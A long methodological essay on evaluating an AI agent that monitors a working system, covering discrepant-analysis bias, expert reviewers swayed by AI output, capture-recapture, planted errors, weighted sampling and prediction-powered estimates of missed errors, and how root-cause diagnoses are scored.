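Subtil and colleagues cite seven papers from 1997 to 2001 that criticise retesting only the samples on which tests disagree, and one that defends it. Laboratories still use the practice, partly because it is cheap. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* (2018) cites limited budget and time as the reason for using it. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), a study of a test for respiratory viruses, also retested only the disagreements and used the result on which two of three methods agreed as the reference.

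A better argument is that leaving the reference uncorrected can be worse. Subtil and colleagues consider a new test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a population where 10% have the condition. They have two reference tests, each with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If all three tests make mistakes independently, the paper's formulas give the new test a measured sensitivity of 56% against one reference test, and 94% after the other reference test resolves the disagreements. The method reduces the error from 34 points to four.

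Discrepant analysis comes closest to the truth in this setting in most cases when sensitivity and specificity are considered together. Subtil and colleagues still warn that it tends to overestimate, which they consider more serious in medicine than in some other fields. Overestimation is also serious for an agent that monitors a working system, because an owner who believes an inflated detection rate may withdraw the staff who would have caught the errors the agent missed.

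The defence also depends on how common the condition is. With the same tests and a prevalence of 0.5%, the formulas give a measured sensitivity of 85%, still close to the true 90%, even though three quarters of the positive resolved labels would be wrong.

A reference that leaves out the new test can do almost as well. Suppose everyone is given both reference tests, and a person counts as positive only if both are positive. At the original prevalence of 10%, measured sensitivity is then 85%, which is too low by about as much as the discrepant analysis figure is too high. A laboratory can run a second test on every sample, but few evaluators could pay experts to read 10,000 runs.

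The usual fix is to have the resolver examine a random sample of the agreements as well as all the disagreements. If experts read one agreement in ten, each error they find there counts as ten. The FDA accepts estimates corrected this way if the resolver is a proper reference standard. But *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, says researchers still need to establish whether such modified designs remove or reduce the bias. The two positions are compatible because weighting corrects for the choice of cases but not for a resolver's mistakes.

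When errors are rare, a sample of the remaining runs can also miss them. In the running example, 9,894 runs were neither flagged nor recorded, and four of them contain errors. Experts who read a tenth of these runs would miss all four about two times in three, and measured detection would stay at 87%. If they found one, it would count as ten, and measured detection would fall to 71%. The estimated number of hidden errors is correct on average, but the estimate from any single audit of this size could be far off.

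### When experts see the agent's answer

Besides the choice of cases, the way reference labels are set can bias the results. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) assessed an AI program that a hospital used to detect blood clots in the lungs. Where the program and the radiologist's report agreed, the study used their shared answer as the reference label. Two doctors reviewed the disagreements, and they could see the program's output, which could have influenced them.

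*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how experts respond to an AI system's mistakes. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities alone. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had told them that the system could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were planted errors, at least two points away from the original score.

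The experts marked disagreement with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the system's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with a rate of 29% for errors of two points and 55% for errors of four. They seldom revised their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when they saw a planted error and 17% when they saw a correct score.

Experts were often right to leave a score alone, because they had already given an independent one. When they revised a score after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the wrong answer. The planted errors therefore misled few experts, but most went unchallenged, which was the larger problem.

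In discrepancy review, the effect of this passivity depends on which label is kept when a reviewer doesn't object. Suppose a disputed flag becomes a labelled error unless the reviewer objects, and reviewers object as often as these experts did. They would accept about 34 of the running example's 60 false flags and 14 of its 16 disputed real errors, which gives a measured precision of 72%. If the old label is kept instead, passive reviewers leave errors that the agent correctly flagged unlabelled. Engineers reading logs may be more or less alert than teachers watching videos, so the 72% only illustrates the size of the risk.

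The study also shows how an AI system can influence the labels used to score it. One researcher set the final labels after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and the system's comments. Dong and colleagues also calculated a consensus from the experts' first-round scores, which the system could not have influenced. They then ran a second version of the system on a different model.

| Version of the system | Average error against the final labels | Average error against the experts' first-round consensus |
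|---|---|---|
| Gemini, the version in the expert study | 0.55 points | 0.85 points |
| GPT, run for comparison | 1.00 points | 0.87 points |

The two versions are about equally accurate when scored against the experts' own consensus, but the Gemini version looks almost twice as accurate as the other when scored against the final labels.

Some of this advantage may be deserved. The system detected that a video put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, a mistake all 12 experts missed. The researcher also departed from the system's score on 47% of the ratings, so the final labels aren't just a copy. But if the comments had only made the labels more accurate, the GPT version's error should probably have fallen too, and instead it grew. The final labels probably reflect some of the Gemini version's scoring tendencies.

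### AI assistance under an independent reference

A crossover study shows how a conclusion about AI assistance can change with the reference used as ground truth. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students each checked 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, at least 28 days apart, once with an intentionally imperfect AI classifier and once without.

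The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images without seeing those labels or the classifier's answers. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as too uncertain to count as either healthy or diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

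The smaller gain came mostly from leaving out the 23 uncertain images. On the 27 clear ones, the gain was also small with the collection's labels and could have been due to chance. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the uncertain ones as either all healthy or all diseased, they again found no clear benefit. The panel's members often disagreed about the exact grade, so their labels aren't necessarily better than the collection's.

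The apparent benefit came from students changing their answers. On the 23 uncertain images, after seeing the classifier's answer, they switched to the collection's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The classifier had learned from other images in the same collection, so it moved students towards the collection's conventions on images that the panel couldn't classify. The scoring counted this as higher accuracy. Baltay and colleagues found no evidence that the classifier and the labels shared a tendency to miss disease.

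These students were untrained, and experts may be harder to sway. Still, an agent tuned on a company's old tickets could lead reviewers to label doubtful incidents the way similar ones were labeled in those tickets. Agreement with the record would then rise without anyone having learned what caused the incidents.

### What the remedies fix and what they leave

Blind review keeps the agent's answer from swaying experts, as long as they can't guess it. In the running example, 76 of the 82 disputed cases are flags, so an expert who knows that every case is a dispute could guess the agent's answer nearly every time. Mixing in cases on which the agent and the record agree makes guessing harder. If those extra cases are a random sample, they also help estimate the hidden errors. Without them, even perfectly blind review would leave measured detection at 87%.

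Known-answer items, like the hidden test claims in *DeepFact*, measure reviewers' mistakes, and an evaluator can use those rates to correct a score. Suppose reviewers accept $y$ of $n$ disputed flags, and the known items show that they accept a share $a$ of real errors and a share $b$ of false flags. The estimated number of real errors among the disputed flags is

$$\frac{y - bn}{a - b}$$

If reviewers accept 28 of the 76 disputed flags, with $a$ at 100% and $b$ at 20%, the estimate is 16 real errors, and corrected precision returns to 40%. The correction is sensitive to $b$. An evaluator who had only a few known items and estimated $b$ at 10% would get about 23 real errors and a precision of 47%. The known items also have to be as subtle as natural errors, since Dong and colleagues' experts caught large mistakes almost twice as often as small ones. The items test only how reviewers judge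 the cases they read, so they can't be used to estimate errors in the unread runs.

A frozen final test set prevents the agent from influencing the labels, because experts label the runs before the agent processes them and nobody changes the labels in response to its output. The FDA similarly advises that a new reference standard be independent of the new test's results and ideally be in place before anyone collects samples. But freezing the labels preserves their mistakes. If the evaluator froze the operating record, the agent's measured precision would stay at 24% however many of its disputed flags were right. A random set of 1,000 runs would also contain only about five errors, too few to measure detection well.

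Reporting scores before and after review shows readers how much the review changed. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), a study of a test for infected joints, calculated performance from the original comparison and reported its investigation of the disagreements separately. But the true rate may not lie between the two scores. If the operating record had contained 28 of the errors the agent flagged and 2 of those it missed, measured detection would be 93% before a perfect review of the flags and 95% after it, while the true rate would be 80%.

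If an evaluator hasn't checked any of the runs where the agent flagged no error and the record shows none, they can at least label the score accurately, as "detection among known errors". The FDA asks for similar labeling when no proper reference standard exists. Test makers then report "positive percent agreement" with the older test, because they can't claim to have measured sensitivity.

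## Estimating the errors that nobody found

To report a true detection rate instead of "detection among known errors", an evaluator needs to know how many errors the agent missed, including those that staff never recorded. In the running example, the agent missed ten errors, four of which are not in any record. An evaluator can estimate the number of missed errors without having experts read all 10,000 runs. The methods differ in cost and precision, and each relies on an assumption that its own data can't confirm.

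### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

The simplest method is to pick some of the 9,900 unflagged runs at random and have experts read them. Suppose they read 300 and find no errors. There could still be many in the other 9,600. If a share $p$ of the unflagged runs contains an error, the chance that 300 random runs include none is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that 300 random runs include no error is about 5%, and it is smaller for larger $p$. The clean sample therefore rules out shares above 1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same limit, 3/300, with less arithmetic. It works because the chance of no error in $n$ random runs, $(1-p)^n$, is close to $e^{-np}$ for small $p$, and $e^{-np}$ is about 5% when $np$ is 3.

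One per cent of 9,900 runs is 99 missed errors. The agent found 40, so its detection rate could be as low as 40/139, or 29%. It actually missed ten, which makes the true rate 80%, but this audit can't rule out 29% or 100%. About three in four audits like this one would find none of the ten missed errors.

If the experts find one error, it counts as 33 missed errors, because they read one run in 33. The estimate of missed errors then rises from zero to 33, and the estimated detection rate falls from 100% to 55%. The 95% upper limit rises to about 157 missed errors, which would mean a detection rate of 20%.

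A much larger audit would help, but few teams could afford it. To rule out a detection rate below two thirds, the evaluator has to show that the agent missed at most 20 errors. This would require experts to read about 1,500 unflagged runs without finding an error. Because the unflagged runs actually contain ten errors, a sample of that size would include none of them only about one time in five. If the experts did find an error, they would have to read more runs.

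The calculation also assumes that experts recognise every error they read. If they recognise only three quarters of them, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is consistent with up to 132 missed errors instead of 99, and a detection rate as low as 23%. Experts also can't find an error that leaves no trace in the logs, however large the audit.

Experts or tests can also report errors that aren't there, and when models miss few real errors, these false ones can make up much of the count of misses. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether language models can spot bugs in hardware designs written as code. The initial set had 120 pairs of designs, one correct and one buggy. On inspection, six of the "buggy" designs worked the same way as their correct counterparts and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

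### Comparing two finders

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. An evaluator can treat the errors found by the agent and those found by staff as the two catches, provided that experts have first removed the agent's false flags.

The agent found 40 real errors and the staff recorded 30, with 24 in common. The staff therefore recorded 24 of the agent's 40, or 60%. If they also recorded 60% of all errors, then their 30 entries are 60% of the total, which must be 50. In general, if two finders find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

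$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

The two finders found 46 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that four remain hidden, which is correct. Making this estimate didn't require reading any more runs. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 46 to 55 errors in total.

That range covers chance variation but assumes that the two finders work independently, which means staff are as likely to record an error the agent missed as one it found. In the next table, the staff record a different set of 30 errors in each row, and the true total is always 50.

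| The 30 errors in the record | Found by both | Found by neither | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 that the agent flagged and 6 that it missed | 24 | 4 | 50 |
| 28 that the agent flagged and 2 that it missed | 28 | 8 | 43 |
| 20 that the agent flagged and 10 that it missed | 20 | 0 | 60 |

If the overlap is 28 because both finders mostly catch the same easy errors, the estimate falls to 43, which implies one hidden error when there are eight. If the overlap is 20 because the staff are better at finding what the agent misses, the estimate includes ten errors that don't exist.

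Capture-recapture gives the same detection rate as scoring the agent on the operating record alone, and it has the same weakness. Dividing the 40 errors the agent found by the estimated total of 50 gives 80%, the same as the 24 of 30 recorded errors that it flagged. The two rates are always equal because $n_1/\hat{N}$ equals $m/n_2$. But capture-recapture also estimates how many errors exist in total and how many are still hidden.

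Evidence from software suggests that independence often fails. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models searched the code of 20 open-source projects as it stood at the start of 2025. The known errors were 2,457 bugs in that code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Other models found a bug 5% of the time if none of nine runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found it, and 87% of the time if all nine did. Had the models picked bugs at random within each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

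Two AI agents are a poor pair for capture-recapture. A Luna run reported 2,774 findings on average, and 57% of one run's findings turned up in another. Pairing two such runs gives an estimated total of about 4,900. But Luna found only 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers found, so pairing a run with the maintainers gives about 36,500. Neither estimate is a reliable count of bugs, partly because some findings are false, but changing only the second finder raises the estimate more than sevenfold.

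The choice of agent can matter nearly as much. In *Active-SWE* (2026), human experts found that 48% of the valid bugs reported by Claude Opus 4.8 were already on record, compared with 9.6% for GPT-5.5. By the formula, the true number of bugs would be about twice the recorded number based on Claude Opus 4.8's reports and about ten times based on GPT-5.5's.

The formula can fail when the finders have very different skills. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, describes a case in which four human reviewers found 14 valid flaws and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap. An overlap of one would imply 196 flaws in total and an overlap of two would imply 98, while with no overlap the formula divides by zero. Half of the flaws the humans found concerned the design of the experiments. The AI reviewer's findings were spread more evenly, and five of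 them concerned the method's applicability and limitations, which the humans had largely neglected. The lack of overlap is therefore probably due more to differences in what the reviewers looked for than to a huge number of undiscovered flaws.

Adding more finders helps only if some of them can find what the others can't. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which publications belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 publications that proved eligible, seven appeared in only one set each, always one produced by people. The study could confirm a publication as eligible only if at least one of its original workflows had put it forward, so, as the paper notes, the comparison can't show how many eligible publications all of them missed.

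Two practical mistakes can also distort the overlap. Tickets that staff open because the agent raised an alert aren't independent finds, and counting them makes the agent look better. The overlap will also be too small if an evaluator doesn't recognise that a flag on Monday and a ticket on Thursday concern the same fault. Missing four of the 24 matches in the example would raise the estimated total from 50 to 60.

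### Planting errors

An evaluator can estimate an agent's detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the agent finds. Suppose engineers plant 50 errors in the example process and the agent flags 40 of them, for an estimated detection rate of 80%. Since the agent also found 40 natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is 40/0.8, or 50, of which it missed an estimated ten. The 95% interval for the detection rate, 67% to 89%, corresponds to a total of between 45 and 60 natural errors.

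*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) used planted errors alongside human checks. It describes a system built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers, such as an incorrect formula or a table that contradicts the text. To measure precision, the team chose 60 published papers in which the system had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. Team members read all 316 flags in those papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

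Checking the system's flags couldn't reveal the mistakes it had missed, so the team took five papers that its members had helped write, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. Some were simple, such as a miscalculation or a wrong citation, while others required advanced mathematics to notice. The system read each copy three times and found 60% of the planted mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

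Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes the system missed in the 60 papers. If the 263 confirmed mistakes are 60% of the total, there are about 438, and the system missed about 175. Treating the 90 planted mistakes as independent gives a detection rate between about 50% and 70%, which means the system missed between about 110 and 260. The true uncertainty is larger, because all 90 come from five papers and a small group of people chose them.

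All of this depends on planted mistakes being as hard to find as natural ones. People who plant mistakes in their own papers can more easily make them convincing and be sure they are actually mistakes. But people can only plant mistakes they can think of, and the natural ones that survived peer review in published papers may be subtler. Bianchi and colleagues don't compare the two kinds, so the 60% could be too high or too low.

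Mahmud compared natural and artificial bugs in hardware designs. The natural bugs came from language models' failed attempts to write a design. Software created the artificial ones by changing a single operator in a correct design, for example by flipping a comparison. On the same 42 designs, 12 models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, and ten of the 12 did no worse on the artificial bugs than on the natural ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, whereas a language model's bug is in code that was written to look right.

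These correspond to detection rates of 94.4% and 98.2%, but an evaluator who used the artificial bugs to estimate how many natural ones the models missed would arrive at only a third of the true number. The same error could occur in the running example. If the planted errors are easier to catch than the natural ones and the agent catches 48 of the 50 planted, the evaluator would estimate a detection rate of 96% and conclude that the agent missed two natural errors instead of ten.

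Simple planting tools also can't easily produce some kinds of natural error. In *PROBE*, 18% of the bugs that maintainers fixed were missing code for an input the program was supposed to handle, and changing one operator is unlikely to create such a gap. An evaluator could instead reintroduce old errors from the operating record. These are natural, but because somebody found all of them, they may still be easier to detect than the errors nobody found.

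Evaluators plant errors despite these problems because natural ones are hard to collect. *Tricky²* (2026), which adds bugs written by language models to programs that already contain human bugs, says that natural faults from AI coding tools would be more realistic. But collecting them at scale is infeasible because few records show which code an AI wrote and companies restrict access to their code.

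### Reading suspicious cases more often

In a random audit, experts spend most of their time reading runs without errors. An evaluator can instead have them read a larger share of the runs that look suspicious, then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. A run that had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten runs. Statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson weighting.

Without sampling weights, a sample rich in errors gives a misleading error rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) includes a set of 500 translated passages, chosen to contain many doubtful ones. A human reader found errors in 190 of them (38%), and the paper warns that this figure is not an estimate of how common errors are.

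Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) show in *AMLworld-Compact* how much removing legitimate transactions from a test set can inflate precision. They started with 1,015,669 synthetic bank transactions, of which 1,251 involve money laundering. Running a language model on each transaction would take over a million prompts, so they kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and only 2,502 legitimate ones. A program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on this reduced set, but 0.123% on the full one.

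Weighting the sampled transactions gives an estimate for the full set. Nitarach and colleagues kept all 363 legitimate transactions that existing detection software rated most suspicious, so each of those counts once. The other 2,139 represent more than a million, so each counts as about 474 on average, and a false flag on one of them adds about 474 false flags to the estimate.

Seven language models had an unweighted precision of 32% to 34% on the reduced set, but after weighting they did about as well as flagging every transaction. The prompts did not clearly identify which transaction to judge, so we can infer little about the models' ability from this result. It does show that a useless detector can get a respectable unweighted score.

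The weighted estimates are sometimes imprecise. In tests with older detection software, the typical error in F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, was at most 2.6 percentage points. But the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average, because the method can't rule out false flags among the many transactions it left out.

*AMLworld-Compact* can measure detection exactly because its makers generated the data and know every illicit transaction. An evaluator looking for unknown errors has no complete list of them and must decide how much of the review to devote to suspicious runs. Suppose experts can read 300 of the example's 9,900 unflagged runs, and software classes 1,000 of the 9,900 as suspicious. Those 1,000 contain eight of the ten missed errors, and the 8,900 ordinary runs contain the other two.

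| Suspicious runs read | Ordinary runs read | Standard deviation of the estimated number of missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 18 |
| 125 | 175 | 12 |
| 250 | 50 | 19 |
| 290 | 10 | 42 |

The split in the first row is roughly what a random sample would contain. Reviewing more of the suspicious runs improves the estimate at first, then makes it worse. In the last row, most audits would find no errors in the ten ordinary runs, but each error found there would count as 890. Even with the best of these splits, the estimate's standard deviation is larger than the ten errors being estimated, so 300 reviews are too few however the evaluator divides them.

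*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation. At Pinterest, a daily sample estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks the rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from existing safety software. In the simulation, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46% compared with using views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favours risky items much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

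A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much worse at telling violations from harmless content, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate remained correct on average. In daily use at Pinterest, the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

### Correcting AI labels with a small expert sample

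A language model can label every run cheaply, but its labels contain mistakes. On the 500 translated passages, a panel of language models caught 97.4% of the 190 errors that the human reader found, but its precision was only 64.5%, so it reported about 287 errors in total.

Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels on a sample to correct such a count. Let $f_i$ be the AI's label for run $i$, 1 for an error and 0 for none, and $y_i$ the expert's label. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the evaluator selects the run for expert reading. The estimated number of errors is

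$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{all runs}} f_i + \sum_{\text{runs experts read}} \frac{y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}$$

The first sum is the AI's own count. The second estimates how far that count is off, using the same weights as before.

Suppose the 9,900 unflagged runs contain 10 real errors. An AI labeller reads all the runs and marks 30 as errors, of which 8 are real and 22 are false. Experts read all 30, so $\pi_i$ is 1 for those runs and the correction is −22. They also read a random one in ten of the remaining 9,870 runs, which contain the two errors the labeller missed. If they find neither, the estimate is 30 − 22 = 8. If they find one, it counts as ten and the estimate is 18. The estimate is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. An estimate from a random audit with the same number of expert reviews, 1,017, would have a standard deviation of about 9.

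The estimate is right on average however bad the AI's labels are, as long as the evaluator knows the selection probabilities and none of them is zero. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that researchers with missing data usually have to guess why values are missing, whereas here the evaluator decides which cases experts read. The guarantee fails if experts choose convenient cases or skip difficult ones. It also fails if they read only the runs the agent flagged, because every unflagged run then has a selection probability of zero and weighting can't correct for their absence.

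Bad AI labels don't bias the result, but they save little human labeling. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when AI labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between AI and human scores. The paper derives this for comparing two translation systems, where each score is a difference between the two, but the same principle applies to a single count.

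Kim calculates how many expert ratings a study needs when AI ratings supplement them. Suppose 200 expert ratings alone would give the desired precision, and AI ratings account for 70% of the variation in expert ratings. With 2,000 AI ratings, the evaluator needs only 65 expert ratings. Adding more AI ratings helps less and less, because the study still needs at least 60 expert ratings, or 30% of the original 200.

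Rare errors make such savings harder to achieve. The agent in the running example labels 99.3% of runs correctly, but the correlation between its flags and the real errors is only 0.56. The square of that correlation is 0.32, so using the flags as the AI labels would save about a third of the expert reviews in a simple random sample. A planned sample of 200 runs would still need at least 137 expert reviews, and with a prevalence of 0.5%, those 137 runs would contain fewer than one error on average.

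Gao and colleagues found that when there are few human labels, the usual significance test for prediction-powered estimates can too often indicate a difference where none exists. They propose a different test for such cases. Using the AI's scores alone would be worse. With one AI judge, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time.

Choosing which cases experts read can save more of their time. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used AI labels to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in grants to US universities was for research. The only evidence was 121,070 short descriptions of what the grants were for. Eight sets of AI-based predictions gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with a sample of 651 human-labelled descriptions, the totals agreed to within $0.4 billion.

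Koomullil then replayed the sampling with a budget of 100 human labels. Favouring descriptions that covered a lot of money and that the AI was likely to get wrong reduced the typical error by 42%, compared with choosing by money alone. Every description needed a minimum probability of selection, because the intervals were too narrow without one. Human disagreement mattered more than the sampling method. The total moved by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, depending on which of three readers supplied the labels.

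Two other methods from 2026 trade the guarantee of being right on average for smaller typical errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the AI judge's detection and false-alarm rates together with the failure rate, and keeps the judge's rates within a plausible range. In the paper's tests, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest reductions when there were few human labels. But the range comes from the human-labelled cases, and a sample with only one or two real errors would hardly narrow down the judge's detection rate.

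*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the data and sends experts the one in which AI judges agree with one another about as much as they do on the full set. This reduced the number of expert labels needed by 32.5%. The method estimates how closely an AI judge agrees with experts, which can help an evaluator decide whether to use that judge, but it doesn't count missed errors.

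### When false alarms outnumber rare errors

All these estimates treat the expert's label as correct. If the final labels contain even a few false alarms, these can outnumber the real errors. Dobi and colleagues work this out for Pinterest, where a language model labels the sampled content. With a true prevalence $\theta$, a labeller that detects a share $r$ of violations and wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless content will report a prevalence of

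$$r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will measure a prevalence of 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. About half of the violations it reports are false. False positives add about 0.1 percentage points to the measurement, while missed violations subtract only 0.01, so the false-positive rate matters far more when violations are rare. Pinterest's engineers therefore tune the labeller's instructions to reduce false positives first.

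The unflagged runs in the running example have the same prevalence of errors, about 0.1% (ten in 9,900). Reviewers who caught all ten but also misjudged one healthy run in a thousand would report about 20 missed errors, lowering the agent's apparent detection rate from 80% to 67%. Prediction-powered inference would not remove this bias if the experts themselves made these mistakes, because it corrects the AI's labels towards theirs.

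An evaluator who knows $r$ and $f$ can correct the measured prevalence by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $r - f$, much like the correction for disputed flags. But measuring such a small $f$ takes many healthy runs. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to judge 3,000 verified healthy runs with no false alarms to show that $f$ is at most 0.1%, and even that limit is as large as the prevalence being measured. Rechecking the errors that the audit finds usually takes less work, because an audit of unflagged runs turns up so few supposed errors that a panel could re-examine every one. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate jumps, the company sends the violations that most influence the result to specialists before accepting the change.

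## Why the accuracy of a diagnosis is hard to measure

A run either contains an error or it doesn't, but a diagnosis is harder to grade because several statements about the cause of a failure can all be true. The agent in the running example detected 40 of the 50 errors. The share of those 40 that it diagnosed correctly depends on which statements the evaluator accepts and on whether the agent had enough evidence to identify the cause.

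### One failure with several causes

In the payment failure from Zhao, Qian and colleagues' survey, a new release with no limit on its cache filled the memory, stalled the payment service and left users with timeouts.

The missing limit, the full memory and the stalls all caused the timeouts, since users would have noticed nothing if any one of them had been prevented. The code review that let the release through could also be called a cause. People with different jobs will want different answers. The engineer on duty needs to know which release to roll back, a programmer needs to know which setting to change, and a manager may care most about the review.

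Whoever writes the label has to choose one diagnosis. Suppose the label has two fields, the component ("payment service") and the fault type ("wrong configuration"). Here is how five possible answers would score.

| Agent's answer | Both fields match | Component matches | Type matches | Likely expert view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service, wrong configuration: the cache has no limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
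| Payment service, memory exhaustion | No | Yes | No | True, but one step short of the cause |
| Copy 2 of the payment service, wrong configuration: the cache has no limit | No | No | Yes | Correct, with the component named too narrowly |
| Checkout service, wrong configuration: too many retries | No | No | Yes | Made the failure worse but did not start it |
| Checkout service, slow responses | No | No | No | Restates the symptom |

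Type matching accepts three of the five answers, component matching accepts two, and requiring both fields to match leaves only one. Type matching accepts the answer that blamed the retry setting, although changing that setting would leave the cache growing. It rejects "memory exhaustion", although that answer would at least lead an engineer to the right service.

Engineers, too, can identify the right type of fault but place it in the wrong component. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) describes a driverless mining truck that stopped at the edge of a ramp and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed-limit control for lacking hysteresis, a margin that stops a control from switching back and forth around a threshold. The fix added hysteresis to a different component, which searches for ground the truck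 can't drive on and switches off above a certain speed. Scoring that compares only the type of fault would count the reporter's theory as correct.

The labels in a published benchmark can name causes at different levels of a system. OpenRCA, which Xu and colleagues released in 2025, contains 335 failures from three systems. For each failure, an agent gets 30 minutes of monitoring data and must identify one or more of the component, the reason and the time of onset. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) examines the labels of 70 failures in one deployment of OpenRCA's online shop. The component is a machine in 26 of them, a whole service in 25, and a single running copy of a service in 19. All 25 service-level labels give a reason that applies to a container, the package in which one copy runs, so even a single label can mix levels.

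Gopal and Krishnan also measured how much this matters for one existing diagnostic agent, RCLAgent. It identified the right component in 8 of the 70 cases when names had to match exactly, and in 14 when only the service had to match, regardless of which copy the agent or label referred to. Coarse naming therefore explained six of the apparent mistakes, and the other 56 answers were wrong at either level.

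### Scoring the component and the fault type separately

Many evaluators score the failed service and the fault type separately instead of giving a single verdict. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of root cause analysis (RCA), shows how far apart the two scores can be. Agents had to identify which service had failed, and how, in 375 failures from three demonstration systems. The five fault types were equally common, so guessing the type would be right 20% of the time.

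In one setting, the agent had no specialised tools and wrote its own Python code to analyse the measurements. Running on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, it found the right service in 85.4% of runs but the right fault type in only 41.4%. It had the right service but the wrong type in 46.2% of runs, which means it had both right in 39.2%, only the type right in 2.2% and neither right in 12.4%.

| | Right fault type | Wrong fault type |
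|---|---|---|
| Right service | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong service | 2.2% | 12.4% |

An evaluator could truthfully report this agent's accuracy as 85%, 41% or 39%. A joint score such as the one in *Cloud-OpsBench*, which requires both the component and the fault type to be right, would give 39%.

The choice of score can also change which agent looks better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the Python interface with a full set of 24 specialised tools, accuracy in identifying the faulty service fell to 78.0%, while accuracy in identifying the fault type rose to 49.0%. A team would therefore prefer the Python version for finding where to look but the tools for working out what to repair.

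According to Luo and colleagues, the agent gets fault types wrong because it tends to name a fault after its most prominent symptom. With Python alone, it recognised 28.9% of memory faults and no disk faults, and labelled most of both as processor faults. The specialised tools raised the share of memory faults it recognised to 77.8% but lowered the share for network delays from 84.4% to 50.2%. An average over the five types hides such differences and would mislead an owner whose system mainly suffers network delays.

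In the payment failure, "processor overload" could also describe a real effect of the missing limit, because the service's attempts to clear memory could keep the processor busy. Type matching would give this answer zero, the same score as "packet loss", which has nothing to do with the failure.

### Partial credit for naming an effect

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a framework that deliberately breaks a Kubernetes system and scores an agent's response. The agent chooses the cause from about 24 categories, some of which overlap. For example, a CPU limit set too low and the program slowdown it causes have separate categories. Partial credit is one way to distinguish an answer that names the effect from one that names the cause.

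Odmark and colleagues found in their own audit that, without partial credit, about 17% of the runs in which the agent had reasoned correctly would have scored zero on diagnosis. In these runs, the agent's written explanation described the mechanism correctly, but the agent chose the category for the effect. The researchers therefore introduced a rule that gives the agent 35% of the marks for diagnosis if it picks a category that the test scenario lists as related.

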